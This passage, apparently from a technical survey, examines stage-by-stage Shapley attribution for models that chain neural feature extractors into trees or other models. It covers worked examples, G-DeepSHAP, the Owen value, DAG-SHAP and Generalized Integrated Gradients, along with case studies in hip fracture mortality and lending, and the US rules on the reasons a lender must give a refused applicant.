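In the second baseline, $x_1$ and $x_2$ already have their actual values, so $x_3$ accounts for the whole rise. At the averaged baseline, $h_1$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(0) = 0$, as it is at (0, 0, 0). The result is the same as if the second baseline had been left out. If every stage is linear, the generalised rescale rule gives exact Shapley values.

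Using many baselines is practical because each one needs little computation. A single DeepLIFT backward pass can start from the credit per unit of all 512 learned features at once. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a run of the extractor, 100 baselines take about as long as 300 runs, or 3 seconds at 10 milliseconds per run. Permutation sampling took 78,500 runs for 784 pixels and 100 baselines, with only one order per baseline. G-DeepSHAP also has no sampling error from the choice of orders, but its attributions still depend on which baselines one draws. Chen and colleagues found that 1,000 baselines gave consistent results.

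### A surgical model and linked classifiers

van de Beld, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Feature importance to explain multimodal prediction models. A clinical use case*, used the same chain rule to explain predictions of death within 30 days of hip fracture surgery. Their data covered 1,669 patients aged 71 or over, of whom 131 died. Separate networks turned 76 facts about each patient, a hip X-ray, a chest X-ray and the vital signs during surgery into 16 learned features each. A final network combined these with 17 columns for medicines given during the operation. The model contains no trees, but it has the same boundary between stages.

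The researchers first computed Shapley values for the inputs of the final network and added them up by type of data. The 76 facts accounted for 70.3% of the contributions on average, vital signs for 10.4%, the two X-rays for about 7% each, and medicines for 5.0%. They then passed the credit for the 76 facts back to the individual facts. For one patient, the predicted risk was 80.7%, against an average of 36.2%. These facts added 46 percentage points to the prediction, including 8 for needing help to move from bed to chair.

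These shares describe what the model used, whether or not it was useful. On their own, the image and vital-sign networks ranked patients no better than chance. The full model's AUC (the probability that it ranks a patient who died above one who survived) was 0.78, the same as for a network that used only the 76 facts. Van de Beld and colleagues' printed formula also differs from Chen and colleagues' because it divides each learned feature's credit by the total credit for that type of data instead of by the change in the feature. For two features that change by 2 and 1 and have credits of 0.3 and 0.1, the printed formula gives a total of 1.75 instead of the correct 0.4. The paper states that the contributions in its plots add up correctly, so the formula may be a misprint.

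*Shapley Chains* (Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues, 2023) covers chains of classifiers in which each one predicts a different outcome for the same case, using the earlier predictions as extra inputs. In the paper's example, a model predicts whether a patient is obese and then uses that prediction to help predict psoriasis, a skin disease. Physical activity may get no direct credit for the psoriasis prediction even though it affects the obesity prediction. The method therefore divides the credit that the obesity prediction receives among the obesity classifier's inputs. In longer chains, it adds up the credit each input receives through every route.

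The shares differ from Chen and colleagues' because they use absolute values:

$$W_i = \frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_q |\phi_q|}.$$

Suppose two inputs contributed 3 and −1 to the first prediction, and the second classifier gives that prediction a credit of 0.4. Splitting the credit in proportion to absolute contributions gives the inputs 0.3 and 0.1. The generalised rescale rule divides by the net change of 2 instead, which gives 0.6 and −0.2. Using absolute values prevents very large attributions when contributions nearly cancel, but it removes the signs that show which inputs pushed the prediction down. Ayad and colleagues note that one can use the signed values instead.

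The paper tested the method on the logical functions AND, OR and XOR of two inputs. XOR is true when exactly one input is true, and logistic regression cannot learn it from the two inputs alone. When the chain predicted AND and OR first, the XOR classifier relied on those predictions, and the method traced their credit back to the inputs. When the chain predicted XOR first, both inputs received zero credit. A separate XOR classifier ignores its inputs, so zero is the correct attribution for that model, although the paper presents the indirect contributions as something SHAP misses when applied to separate classifiers. An end-to-end method applied to the whole chain would also give the inputs credit.

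### Explaining a probability or a loss

A function applied to the output of the trees is just one more stage with a single input. The rule therefore multiplies all attributions by the change in the function's value and divides them by the change in its input. Suppose the log-odds rise from 0 to 2, and two inputs have attributions of 1.5 and 0.5:

| What is explained | Baseline | Explained input | First input | Second input |
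|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Loss, if the true answer is yes | 0.69 | 0.13 | −0.42 | −0.14 |
| Loss, if the true answer is no | 0.69 | 2.13 | 1.08 | 0.36 |

The loss, here the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer, measures how wrong the prediction was. A positive loss attribution therefore means that the input made the prediction worse. Switching from log-odds to probability multiplies all the attributions for a given baseline by the same positive number. The ranking of the inputs therefore cannot change with a single baseline, but it can change with several, because each baseline has its own multiplier.

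Chen and colleagues used loss attributions to look for faults in data. They trained boosted trees to predict mortality from American health surveys of 1999 to 2008 and tested them on surveys of 2009 to 2014. In the last two rounds, they deliberately recorded weight in pounds instead of kilograms. The error was hard to see in the ordinary attributions for weight, which kept roughly the same shape. Among people who died, the loss attributions showed that weight was causing many wrong predictions. The error stayed hidden among survivors because the model predicted lower mortality at higher weights, so the inflated figures made its correct predictions more confident.

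### Groups of inputs

A model of gene activity can have thousands of inputs, and readers may care more about groups of genes that work together. If every input belongs to exactly one group, adding up the attributions in each group keeps the same total. But a gene can belong to several groups, and then the sums include its attribution more than once. Chen and colleagues put inputs without a group into a residual group and rescale all the sums.

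Suppose three genes have attributions of 3, 2 and 1, and one group contains genes 1 and 2 while another contains genes 2 and 3. The group sums are 5 and 3, which add up to 8 instead of 6. Multiplying both by 6/8 gives 3.75 and 2.25, which add up to the correct total of 6. The formula in the paper inverts this ratio, and multiplying by 8/6 would raise the total to about 10.7.

The corrected rule can still give groups the wrong sign when inputs have attributions of opposite signs. Suppose gene 1 has an attribution of 3 and gene 2 has −2, for a total of 1. If one group contains both genes and the other contains only gene 2, the group sums are 1 and −2. These add up to −1, so the correction factor is −1, which reverses the sign of both groups. Dividing each shared gene's attribution equally among its groups avoids this and gives the groups 2 and −1.

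Chen and colleagues applied the group rule to models of Alzheimer's disease and breast cancer, and found earlier studies that linked some of the highest-ranked gene groups to each disease. For Alzheimer's disease, the linked groups included ones involved in how cells process energy and purines. These links make the explanations plausible, but they are weak evidence for the rule, since many gene groups have published links to a disease.

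### Firms that keep their models private

The rule uses only the numbers passed between stages, so two firms can explain a joint prediction without showing each other their models. Suppose a bank buys a credit score from another company and uses it in its own model. Chen and colleagues propose that the bank run TreeSHAP on its model and send the company the attribution for the score. The company would then divide this attribution among its own inputs, such as missed payments and length of credit history, and send back the results.

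The firms must agree on the baselines, so both need data on the same people, real or invented. The bank must also send a separate attribution for each baseline. Suppose an applicant's score is 50 points below that of each of two baseline applicants. The gap with the first is due entirely to missed payments, and the bank attributes −0.30 to the score. The gap with the second is due entirely to a short credit history, and the bank attributes −0.10 to the score. Averaged over both baselines, the correct attributions are −0.15 for missed payments and −0.05 for credit history. If the bank sent only its average of −0.20, the company could do no better than split it equally between the two inputs. The company must also explain the exact score it sold, including any rounding or upper limit.

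Model-agnostic methods need only the models' outputs, although Chen and colleagues argue that these methods do not work here because they "need access to every model in the series". The score company could keep its model on its own computers and return scores for altered versions of the applicant's record.

In their simulated lending model, this would take only 520 scores for each baseline. The model has 22 raw inputs, of which three go into a fraud score, nine into a credit score, and the other ten directly into the bank's model. There are $2^3 = 8$ ways to mix actual and baseline values among the fraud score's inputs and $2^9 = 512$ among the credit score's. With those 520 scores, the bank could run its own model on every possible mixture of the 22 inputs. It could then estimate the end-to-end Shapley values by sampling, or compute them exactly, without seeing inside either of the other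 models.

The obstacle is therefore access to the company's scores rather than the mathematics. The company might refuse to provide so many scores because they would help the bank copy its model, or it might charge for each one. With 100 baselines, the bank would need 52,000 scores per applicant. With G-DeepSHAP, the bank sends the company only one number per baseline for each score, and the company returns one number per input. But G-DeepSHAP still depends on the company's cooperation, and its attributions also reveal something about both models.

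### What a US lender must tell a refused applicant

American lenders have a legal reason to want such explanations. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A notice of refusal must give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. Under Regulation B, as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

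Under the official interpretation in *Comment for 1002.9*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The lender must name a factor such as the age of a car even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. It need not explain how the factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is sufficient. There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.

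The interpretation accepts two ways of choosing the reasons for a scoring system. Both look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. The average can be that of all applicants, or of those whose total was at or just above the pass mark. These comparison groups are, in effect, sets of baselines. If a scorecard adds up separate points $s_i(x_i)$ for each factor, the attribution against a set $D$ of baselines is

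$$\phi_i = s_i(x_i) - \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x' \in D} s_i(x'_i),$$

which is exactly the difference that the interpretation describes. Boosted trees do not give separate points to each factor, so a lender that uses them needs another method. The CFPB allows any method with substantially similar results, but it does not explain how to judge similarity when factors interact.

If the lender used a credit score it bought, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also applies. The lender must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of inquiries about the applicant. It must also identify the company that supplied the consumer report (PYMNTS, *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). These disclosures do not replace the reasons for the refusal. If the lender refused because the applicant had fallen behind on debts, it must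 give that reason in the notice.

The CFPB interpretation does not expressly cover a score that the lender buys and uses as only one input to its own model. The lender could arguably name the score itself as the factor it scored, but that would tell the applicant little. The key factors behind the score explain the score, not the lender's decision. Passing the score's attribution back to missed payments or credit history would give a more useful reason, though the interpretation does not require this method.

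The duty to give reasons remains in force in 2026, but on 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars on notices of reasons, one about decisions based on complex algorithms and one about sample forms (*Withdrawn Guidance*). A rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 changed other parts of Regulation B. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists changes to the rules on discrimination claims based on a policy's effects, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, but none to the notice of reasons.

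From 1 January 2027, Colorado will also require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, as Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. Banks will have to show a refused applicant all the data the AI used and provide a way to correct mistakes.

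## When stage-by-stage attributions differ from those of the whole

In the running example, passing credit back one stage at a time gave the three inputs ¼, ¼ and ½, while the end-to-end Shapley values were ⅓ each. Both sets are correctly computed and add up to 1. They differ because TreeSHAP divides the credit equally between two learned features at the boundary between the stages, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ then split one feature's half.

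### One function built in two ways

In 2020, Sundararajan and Najmi objected to applying this kind of calculation to the layers of a single network. The uniqueness theorem behind the Shapley value concerns one function and its inputs. If a method computes Shapley values for each layer separately, the theorem covers each layer but not the attributions that result from chaining them. Those attributions also depend on the quantities passed between layers. Two models can compute the same function through different intermediate quantities, so they can receive different attributions even though they always give the same output.

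Their example is the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$, with a baseline of all zeros and an explained input of all ones. One program multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ first, and another multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$ first:

| Calculation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$, layer by layer | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |
| $x_1\,(x_2 x_3)$, layer by layer | ½ | ¼ | ¼ |
| Either program, end to end | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |

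When every input is 0 or 1, the running example computes the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$. The first learned feature, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, equals $x_1 x_2$, and the tree outputs 1 only if that feature and $x_3$ are both 1. An engineer could keep the tree and rebuild the extractor with $h_1 = x_1$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 + x_3 - 1)$. Every prediction on 0-or-1 inputs would stay the same, but the stage-by-stage attribution of $x_1$ would double and that of $x_3$ would halve.

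The two versions do differ for fractional inputs. At (1, 0.6, 0.6), the original outputs 1 and the rebuilt version outputs 0. Mixing the learned features, as in the earlier thought experiment, gives an example without this limitation. Suppose the extractor outputs $u_1 = h_1 + w h_2$ and $u_2 = h_1 - h_2$, and the classifier undoes the mix before it runs the tree. The model then makes the same prediction as the original for every possible input, whatever the weight $w$ (other than −1). Between the baseline and the explained input, $u_1$ goes from 0 to $1 + w$ and $u_2$ stays at 0, so $u_1$ gets all the credit. By our own calculation, the raw inputs then receive:

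| $w$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| 1 | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |
| 3 | ⅛ | ⅛ | ¾ |
| −2 | −½ | −½ | 2 |

In general, $x_3$ receives $w/(1+w)$, so the engineer can give it any attribution except exactly 1 without changing a single prediction.

### The properties that fail

Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs. An attribution method has implementation invariance if it always gives such networks identical attributions. Methods that only query the model have this property, but stage-by-stage attribution lacks it. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that the property matters because training can produce different parameters for the same function, depending on the random starting point, and the explanation should not depend on which parameters it produced.

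For a single model, symmetry requires two inputs to receive equal attributions if swapping them never changes the output and they have the same baseline value and the same actual value. The product is symmetric in its three inputs, but each way of bracketing it gives one input ½ and the other two ¼ each.

Stage-by-stage attribution can also give credit to an input that has no effect. In this example of our own, the inputs are 0 or 1 and the extractor outputs $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_2$. If $h_2$ is above 0.5, the tree outputs 1 when $h_1$ is above 1.5. Otherwise, it outputs 1 when $h_1$ is above 0.5. The output always equals $x_1$. When both inputs go from 0 to 1, TreeSHAP gives all the credit to $h_1$, and each input accounts for half of the rise in $h_1$. Stage-by-stage attribution therefore gives $x_2$ a credit of ½, although $x_2$ never affects a prediction. Such a result could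 mislead an auditor checking whether a lending model ignores an applicant's sex. Efficiency still holds, and an input with the same value in both cases still gets no credit.

These failures also occur inside ordinary networks. Sundararajan and colleagues compare

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr),$$

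which are equal for all inputs. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an explained input of (3, 1), DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network, but 2 and −1 for the second. In the first, the sum inside the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1, and only half of that movement reaches the output. In the second, it goes from 0 to 1, and all of it does. The end-to-end Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5 for both.

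Gradient methods avoid this problem because the chain rule for derivatives gives the same answer whatever intermediate quantities are used. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross point out in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* that the chain rule does not hold in general for Shapley values. Ratios of finite differences combine correctly along a single chain of numbers, because each denominator cancels the next numerator, but this can fail where several inputs meet.

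### Changes that cancel or nearly cancel

The next two examples are also our own calculations. The extractor has one learned feature, $h = x_1 - x_2$, and the tree outputs 1 if $h$ is above a threshold and 0 otherwise.

| | Full cancellation | Near cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in $x_1$ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Change in $x_2$ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Change in $h$ | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.01 |
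| Change in output | 0 to 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Stage-by-stage attributions | 0, 0 | 100, −99 |
| End-to-end Shapley values | ½, −½ | 1, 0 |

When the inputs fully cancel, the learned feature does not change, so stage-by-stage attribution gives both inputs zero. End to end, switching on $x_1$ first raises the output to 1, and switching on $x_2$ then returns it to 0. In the other order, neither changes the output. Averaging over the two orders gives $x_1$ a value of ½ and $x_2$ a value of −½. If $x_1$ is extra income and $x_2$ is extra debt, the end-to-end values show that one offsets the other, while the two zeros suggest that neither matters.

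Shrikumar and colleagues recognised this danger in DeepLIFT, and their RevealCancel rule reduces it by treating increases and decreases separately. For this one-feature tree, the rule gives ½ and −½. But in an ensemble with many learned features, each feature would need one switch for its increases and another for its decreases. A split on the feature would then depend on both switches, which TreeSHAP cannot handle.

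Shrikumar and colleagues prefer the rescale rule when both movements are only noise, because it gives them zero credit. They tested both rules on a network that detected whether two short patterns were both present in simulated DNA. The rescale rule sometimes gave one of the patterns no credit or negative credit. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this, and keeping the rescale rule in the convolutional layers before it reduced noise.

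When the inputs nearly cancel, $x_1$ alone passes the threshold and $x_2$ never changes the result, so the end-to-end values are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. The stage-by-stage method assigns $h$ 100 per unit of change, which inflates both contributions, as in the earlier example of a very small change.

A jump in the classifier's output causes this inflation. If the classifier were smooth, the ratio of the change in output to the change in $h$ would approach the slope as the change in $h$ shrank. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore recommend using the slope in place of the ratio when a change is close to zero. When $h$ crosses a threshold, however, the output changes by the full height of the jump no matter how little $h$ changes, so the ratio grows without limit as the change in $h$ shrinks. The slope cannot replace the ratio here, because the slope of a tree is zero.

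Averaging over baselines makes the inflated values less extreme but leaves the result unstable. Suppose a change of 0.01 crosses a threshold in one comparison out of 100. Then $x_1$ gets no credit in 99 comparisons and 100 in the other, for a reasonable average of 1. But if each baseline independently has a 1% chance of producing a crossing, a set of 100 baselines has a 37% chance of producing none and a 26% chance of producing at least two. Users can look for such cases by listing the largest credit per unit for each baseline.

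Even without cancellation, the proportional rule ignores where the threshold lies within the component's change. For example, when the inputs to the earlier component with weights 3, 2 and 2 all go from 0 to 1, stage-by-stage attribution gives them 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7 for any threshold between 0 and 7. The end-to-end values are 1/3 each for a threshold of 3.5, but 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 for a threshold of 4.5.

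### When the two methods agree

If every stage is linear, both methods give each input its combined weight times its change, so they agree exactly. Ancona and colleagues show that occlusion, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT also equal the Shapley values for a linear model with a zero baseline. The two methods also agree when only the second stage is linear, if the attributions for the first stage are exact Shapley values, because the Shapley values of a weighted sum are the same weighted sums of the Shapley values. Trees are not linear, so a model with a tree-based second stage meets neither condition.

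Another condition does apply to trees. Suppose the learned features depend on non-overlapping blocks of raw inputs, one block per feature. If all the inputs in a block switch together, switching the block has the same effect on the output as switching its learned feature, so the credit TreeSHAP gives the feature is the exact end-to-end Shapley value of the block. Game theorists call a game played by whole groups the quotient game, and *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023) describes explanations based on it. In the running example, both methods give ½ to the block containing $x_1$ and $x_2$ and ½ to $x_3$. They disagree only when $x_1$ and $x_2$ switch separately.

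The simulated lending model that Chen and colleagues used meets this condition, because no raw input feeds more than one of its parts. For each baseline, the attributions to the two scores and the ten direct inputs are exact Shapley values for twelve players. The bank can therefore rely on the total attribution to the credit score. Only the division of that total among the score's own inputs, such as months since the last missed payment, is approximate.

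If a block feeds several learned features, as each X-ray does in the hip fracture model, the result is exact only if those features switch together. In an image network, the learned features usually depend on overlapping sets of pixels, so the only separate block is the whole image.

### The Owen value

The attributions ¼, ¼ and ½ are also the exact answer to a different question. In 1977, Guillermo Owen proposed a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. As *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains, it counts only the orders in which the members of each group follow one another. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ form one group and $x_3$ another, four of the six orders remain:

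| Order of switching | Change at $x_1$ | Change at $x_2$ | Change at $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_2, x_1, x_3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_3, x_2, x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |

The Owen value leaves out the two orders in which $x_3$ comes between $x_1$ and $x_2$. In formula terms, let there be $m$ groups, and let input $i$ belong to group $G$, which has $s$ members. Then

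$$\phi_i = \sum_{R}\sum_{T} \frac{|R|!\,(m-|R|-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{|T|!\,(s-|T|-1)!}{s!}\,\bigl[v(Q_R \cup T \cup \{i\}) - v(Q_R \cup T)\bigr].$$

Here $R$ runs over all sets of groups other than $G$, $Q_R$ contains all the inputs in those groups, and $T$ runs over all sets of other members of $G$. The first fraction is the Shapley weight between groups, and the second is the weight within the group. If every input forms its own group, the result is the ordinary Shapley value.

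According to *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015), the Owen value is the only rule that is efficient, gives nothing to an input without effect, respects sums, treats interchangeable members of a group alike and treats interchangeable groups alike. Someone who accepts the groups can therefore defend ¼, ¼ and ½ with a uniqueness theorem of their own. But in Sundararajan and Najmi's example, the order of multiplication determines the groups, and the person who wants an explanation may have no reason to care about that order.

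Stage-by-stage attribution does not always give the Owen value. With separate blocks and one learned feature per block, the group totals match, but the shares within a group can differ. The shares match in the running example because $x_1$ and $x_2$ play identical roles. The near-cancellation example has only one group, so the Owen value equals the ordinary Shapley value of (1, 0), while stage-by-stage attribution gives (100, −99). If learned features share raw inputs, the extractor does not define separate groups.

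One can also choose the groups explicitly and compute the Owen value by querying the whole pipeline. A hospital might put the regions of an X-ray in one group and the answers to a questionnaire in another. Two models with the same outputs then receive the same attributions if the groups are the same. The Owen value also requires fewer comparisons than the Shapley value. *ShapBPT* (2026) gives the example of six inputs in groups of two, three and one, where computing the Owen value of an input in the pair takes eight comparisons instead of the 32 required for its Shapley value. With 50 image regions in ten groups of five, the numbers are 8,192 and about $5.6 \times 10^{14}$.

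For images, *ShapBPT* and *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) extend this idea to nested groups, from large areas down to single pixels. The groups come from the picture's content rather than the network, so rebuilding the extractor does not change them.

### Should the internal route count?

The steps of Sundararajan and Najmi's objection are correct, so a defence of stage-by-stage attribution has to question what follows from them. One can argue that an explanation should include the route through the model. When a bank buys a credit score, the boundary between the two models is set by a contract between two firms, not by training. An engineer looking for a fault in one stage wants to know how that stage passed on the attribution. Implementation invariance would rule out any answer that depends on the stages.

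This argument is much weaker for a neural extractor. Nobody chose its learned features for their meaning, and the mixing example shows that switching to an equivalent set of features can change the attributions almost arbitrarily. The argument is also weaker when the explanation is for the person affected. A refused applicant wants to know how their circumstances changed the decision, and if two lenders' models always make the same decisions, both lenders should arguably give that applicant the same reasons.

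The other defence is speed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that G-DeepSHAP is biased as an estimate of the end-to-end Shapley values, and present this as a trade-off for a much faster method. More computation reduces sampling error but not bias. In the running example, the attribution of $x_3$ is ⅙ too high by the end-to-end standard. Permutation sampling has a standard error of ⅙ after only eight orders, and the error keeps shrinking as more are sampled, so G-DeepSHAP's speed is little advantage in this example.

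With many inputs, a biased stage-by-stage estimate can be more accurate than an end-to-end estimate from sampling. In the earlier example with 784 pixels and a single jump, the typical sampling error was still 89% of the Shapley value after 785,000 runs of the pipeline, so a biased estimate that was off by 50% would be closer. The size of the bias depends on the model, so anyone who relies on this argument should compare the two methods on a few cases, with the pixels grouped into regions so that accurate end-to-end values are feasible to compute.

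A fast method by Ancona and colleagues passes averages forwards through a network instead of passing credit backwards. For each possible number of switched-on inputs, it estimates the mean and variance of the sum inside each unit over random sets of that size. It carries these through the layers to estimate the expected output with and without input $i$, and averages the difference over all set sizes. The result directly approximates the end-to-end Shapley value. Extending the method to a network followed by trees would require the probability that a case with randomly switched inputs reaches each leaf.

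Chen and colleagues recommend G-DeepSHAP for debugging models and for finding scientific leads to study further, particularly when the model or the number of inputs is very large. For high-stakes decisions, they say it may be more appropriate to run a method with axiomatic guarantees "to completion" or to use an interpretable model. They make an exception for chains of proprietary models, such as those that use credit scores, because they consider both alternatives infeasible there. But a loan refusal is a high-stakes decision, so the exception covers one of the cases in which the bias could do the most harm. The bank could avoid the bias if the score company agreed to return scores for altered records.

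### Networks built to be explained in layers

Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021), in *Shapley Explanation Networks*, design a network whose layers consist of Shapley values. It is built from Shapley modules, each containing a small neural network that usually has two to four inputs. With so few inputs, a module can try every combination of actual and baseline values, and it outputs the exact Shapley value of each input instead of the small network's own result.

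A shallow version adds up the outputs of many modules. Its attributions are exact because Shapley values are additive. But each module can only represent interactions among its own inputs, so a shallow network with two-input modules cannot compute the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$. A deep version feeds the Shapley values from one layer into the modules of the next, with a baseline of zero from the second layer on. Wang and colleagues prove that its attributions add up to the prediction and that an input at its baseline value gets zero attribution, but they do not claim that the attributions are exact Shapley values.

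They measured the gap on two small datasets. The figures below are average differences from the Shapley values, scaled by the number of inputs and the size of the output:

| Network and explanation | Yeast, 8 inputs | Breast cancer, 30 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow network, built-in attributions | 0.0000002 | 0.0001 |
| Deep network, built-in attributions | 0.050 | 0.017 |
| Deep network, DeepSHAP | 0.307 | 0.120 |
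| Deep network, KernelSHAP with 77 samples | 0.015 | 0.037 |

The deep network's built-in attributions were much closer to the Shapley values than DeepSHAP's were. KernelSHAP's were closer still on the yeast data, but KernelSHAP took about three and a half times as long in a separate timing test.

The design had little effect on accuracy for these datasets. The deep network classified 58.5% of the yeast cases correctly, compared with 57.6% for an ordinary network that needed similar computation, and 95.9% of the breast cancer cases, compared with 96.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it reached 82.1%, compared with 80.0% for a similar convolutional network and 99.7% for the best model at the time. The design needs roughly four times as much computation as an ordinary network with the same number of parameters.

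Training can also shape the attributions, because they are part of the network. When Wang and colleagues added a penalty that favours few non-zero attributions, their measure of sparsity on the breast cancer data rose from 0.21 to 0.84, while accuracy stayed at 96.0%. But the objection about bracketing still applies to the deep version, whose attributions depend on which inputs are combined in which layer. The design also cannot explain an existing pipeline, because a team would have to replace its pretrained extractor, and using that extractor is often the main reason for building the model in stages.

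### Credit for the edges of a graph

In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) assign credit to connections and then add it up for each input. Their method, DAG-SHAP, is for inputs that influence one another, as body weight may influence blood pressure. Its graph has an arrow for each direct influence between inputs and an arrow from each input to the output it affects. The method switches on the arrows one at a time, and each arrow then carries the actual value of the input it starts from. It must switch on the arrows into an input before the arrows out of it. An input's attribution is the total credit of its outgoing arrows, averaged over all permitted orders.

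In one DAG-SHAP example, $X_2$ equals $X_1$ plus a random number between 0 and 1, and the output is the larger of $X_1$ and $X_2$. The explained input is (1, 2) and the baseline output is 0. Switching whole inputs attributes ¾ to $X_1$ and 5/4 to $X_2$, while DAG-SHAP attributes 3/2 and ½. Once both arrows from $X_1$ are on, the expected output is 1.5, so the attribution to $X_2$ is only the ½ that its own random part adds.

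Sun and colleagues criticise older graph methods such as Shapley Flow for giving an intermediate quantity no credit for its own influence, for example the influence of the random part of $X_2$. These methods keep the total credit the same at every cut through the graph, much as G-DeepSHAP does at every stage. The criticism does not apply to a composed model, because the raw inputs fully determine the learned features.

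A composed model can nevertheless be drawn as such a graph, with arrows from the raw inputs to the learned features and from there to the output. We computed the attributions for the running example, whose graph has five arrows and 20 permitted orders. The arrows from the learned features to the output get no credit, because each feature already has its actual value by the time its arrow is turned on. All the credit goes to the raw input whose arrow is turned on last among the three. That input is $x_1$ in seven orders, $x_2$ in seven and $x_3$ in six, so the attributions are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30.

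These values are much closer to ⅓ each than ¼, ¼ and ½ are, but the value for $x_3$ still differs from the other two. If the engineer rebuilt the extractor to combine $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, $x_1$ would receive 0.30 instead. Sun and colleagues state that DAG-SHAP has implementation invariance, but that guarantee assumes a fixed graph of influences among the inputs. Once the graph includes the model's internal connections, building the same function differently changes the graph.

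## Gradients for a classifier whose output jumps

Integrated gradients add up slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the explained input, so they miss any change in the model's output that happens in a jump. Generalized Integrated Gradients (GIG) uses the same line but also includes the jumps. Merrill and colleagues developed it at ZestFinance for lenders' loan-assessment models, which often combine trees with other components.

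### Following the line and crediting the jumps

GIG applies to functions of the form $f(x) = g(x, D(x))$. Here $g$ is continuous, and $D$ contains the outputs of trees that split on the raw inputs. A network that uses the outputs of trees has this form. So do boosted trees whose score a lender converts into a rank, if the conversion is continuous. The calculation has four steps:

1. List the thresholds in the trees and work out where the line crosses them. The line crosses a threshold $t$ on input $i$ at the fraction $\alpha = (t - x'_i)/(x_i - x'_i)$ of the way.
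2. Between crossings, keep the trees' outputs fixed and integrate the gradient of $g$ as usual.
3. At each crossing, compute the output just before and just after, and give the difference to the input whose threshold the line crosses.
4. Add up the results for each input.

Sometimes the line crosses thresholds on several inputs at the same point. Let $C$ be the set of these $k$ inputs, and let $f(S)$ be the output right beside the crossing point when the inputs in $S$ are just past their thresholds and the rest of $C$ are just short of them. The Shapley formula, applied to these $k$ inputs with $f(S)$ in place of $v(S)$, divides the jump among them. This needs $2^k$ evaluations, but $k$ is usually 1. Merrill and colleagues typically found that no more than a few crossings in a thousand involved several inputs. Columns that hold only 0 or 1 are an exception, because programs often put their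 thresholds halfway between the two values, so the line crosses them all at the same point.

*An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (Ward, Kamkar and Budzik, 2020) describes a quick way to find the crossings. The program starts at the top of each tree with the whole line. If both ends of the line fall on the same side of a split, it follows that branch. Otherwise it cuts the line at the threshold and follows each piece down its own branch. At every leaf it records the leaf's value and the position of the cut, and it then merges the sorted lists from all the trees. At worst it visits every leaf once per baseline, which is 64,000 visits for 1,000 trees with 64 leaves each.

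GIG can handle the earlier example in which the trees come first and TreeSHAP fails. In that example, two trees add 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, and the next stage computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2)$ from their sum $s$. If both thresholds are at 0.5, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) crosses them together, and each input receives ½, its Shapley value. If the thresholds are instead at 0.4 for $x_1$ and 0.6 for $x_2$, the sum is 2 after the first crossing, so the output is still 0, and the whole rise happens when $x_2$ crosses. GIG then attributes 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, although the model's outputs for all combinations of 0 and 1 are unchanged. Ward and colleagues state that GIG recovers Shapley values when trees model inputs that are either on or off. By this calculation, GIG is only guaranteed to do so if the line crosses all the thresholds at the same point.

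### The axioms and the uniqueness theorem

Merrill and colleagues start from four familiar requirements: efficiency, respect for sums, equal treatment of interchangeable inputs, and no credit for an input that never affects the output. They add four more:

- *Strong symmetry.* If two functions differ only in that two inputs swap roles, the credits of those inputs swap too. (As printed, this fails even for $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$ when the inputs move different distances, so it has to assume that they share the same start and end values.)
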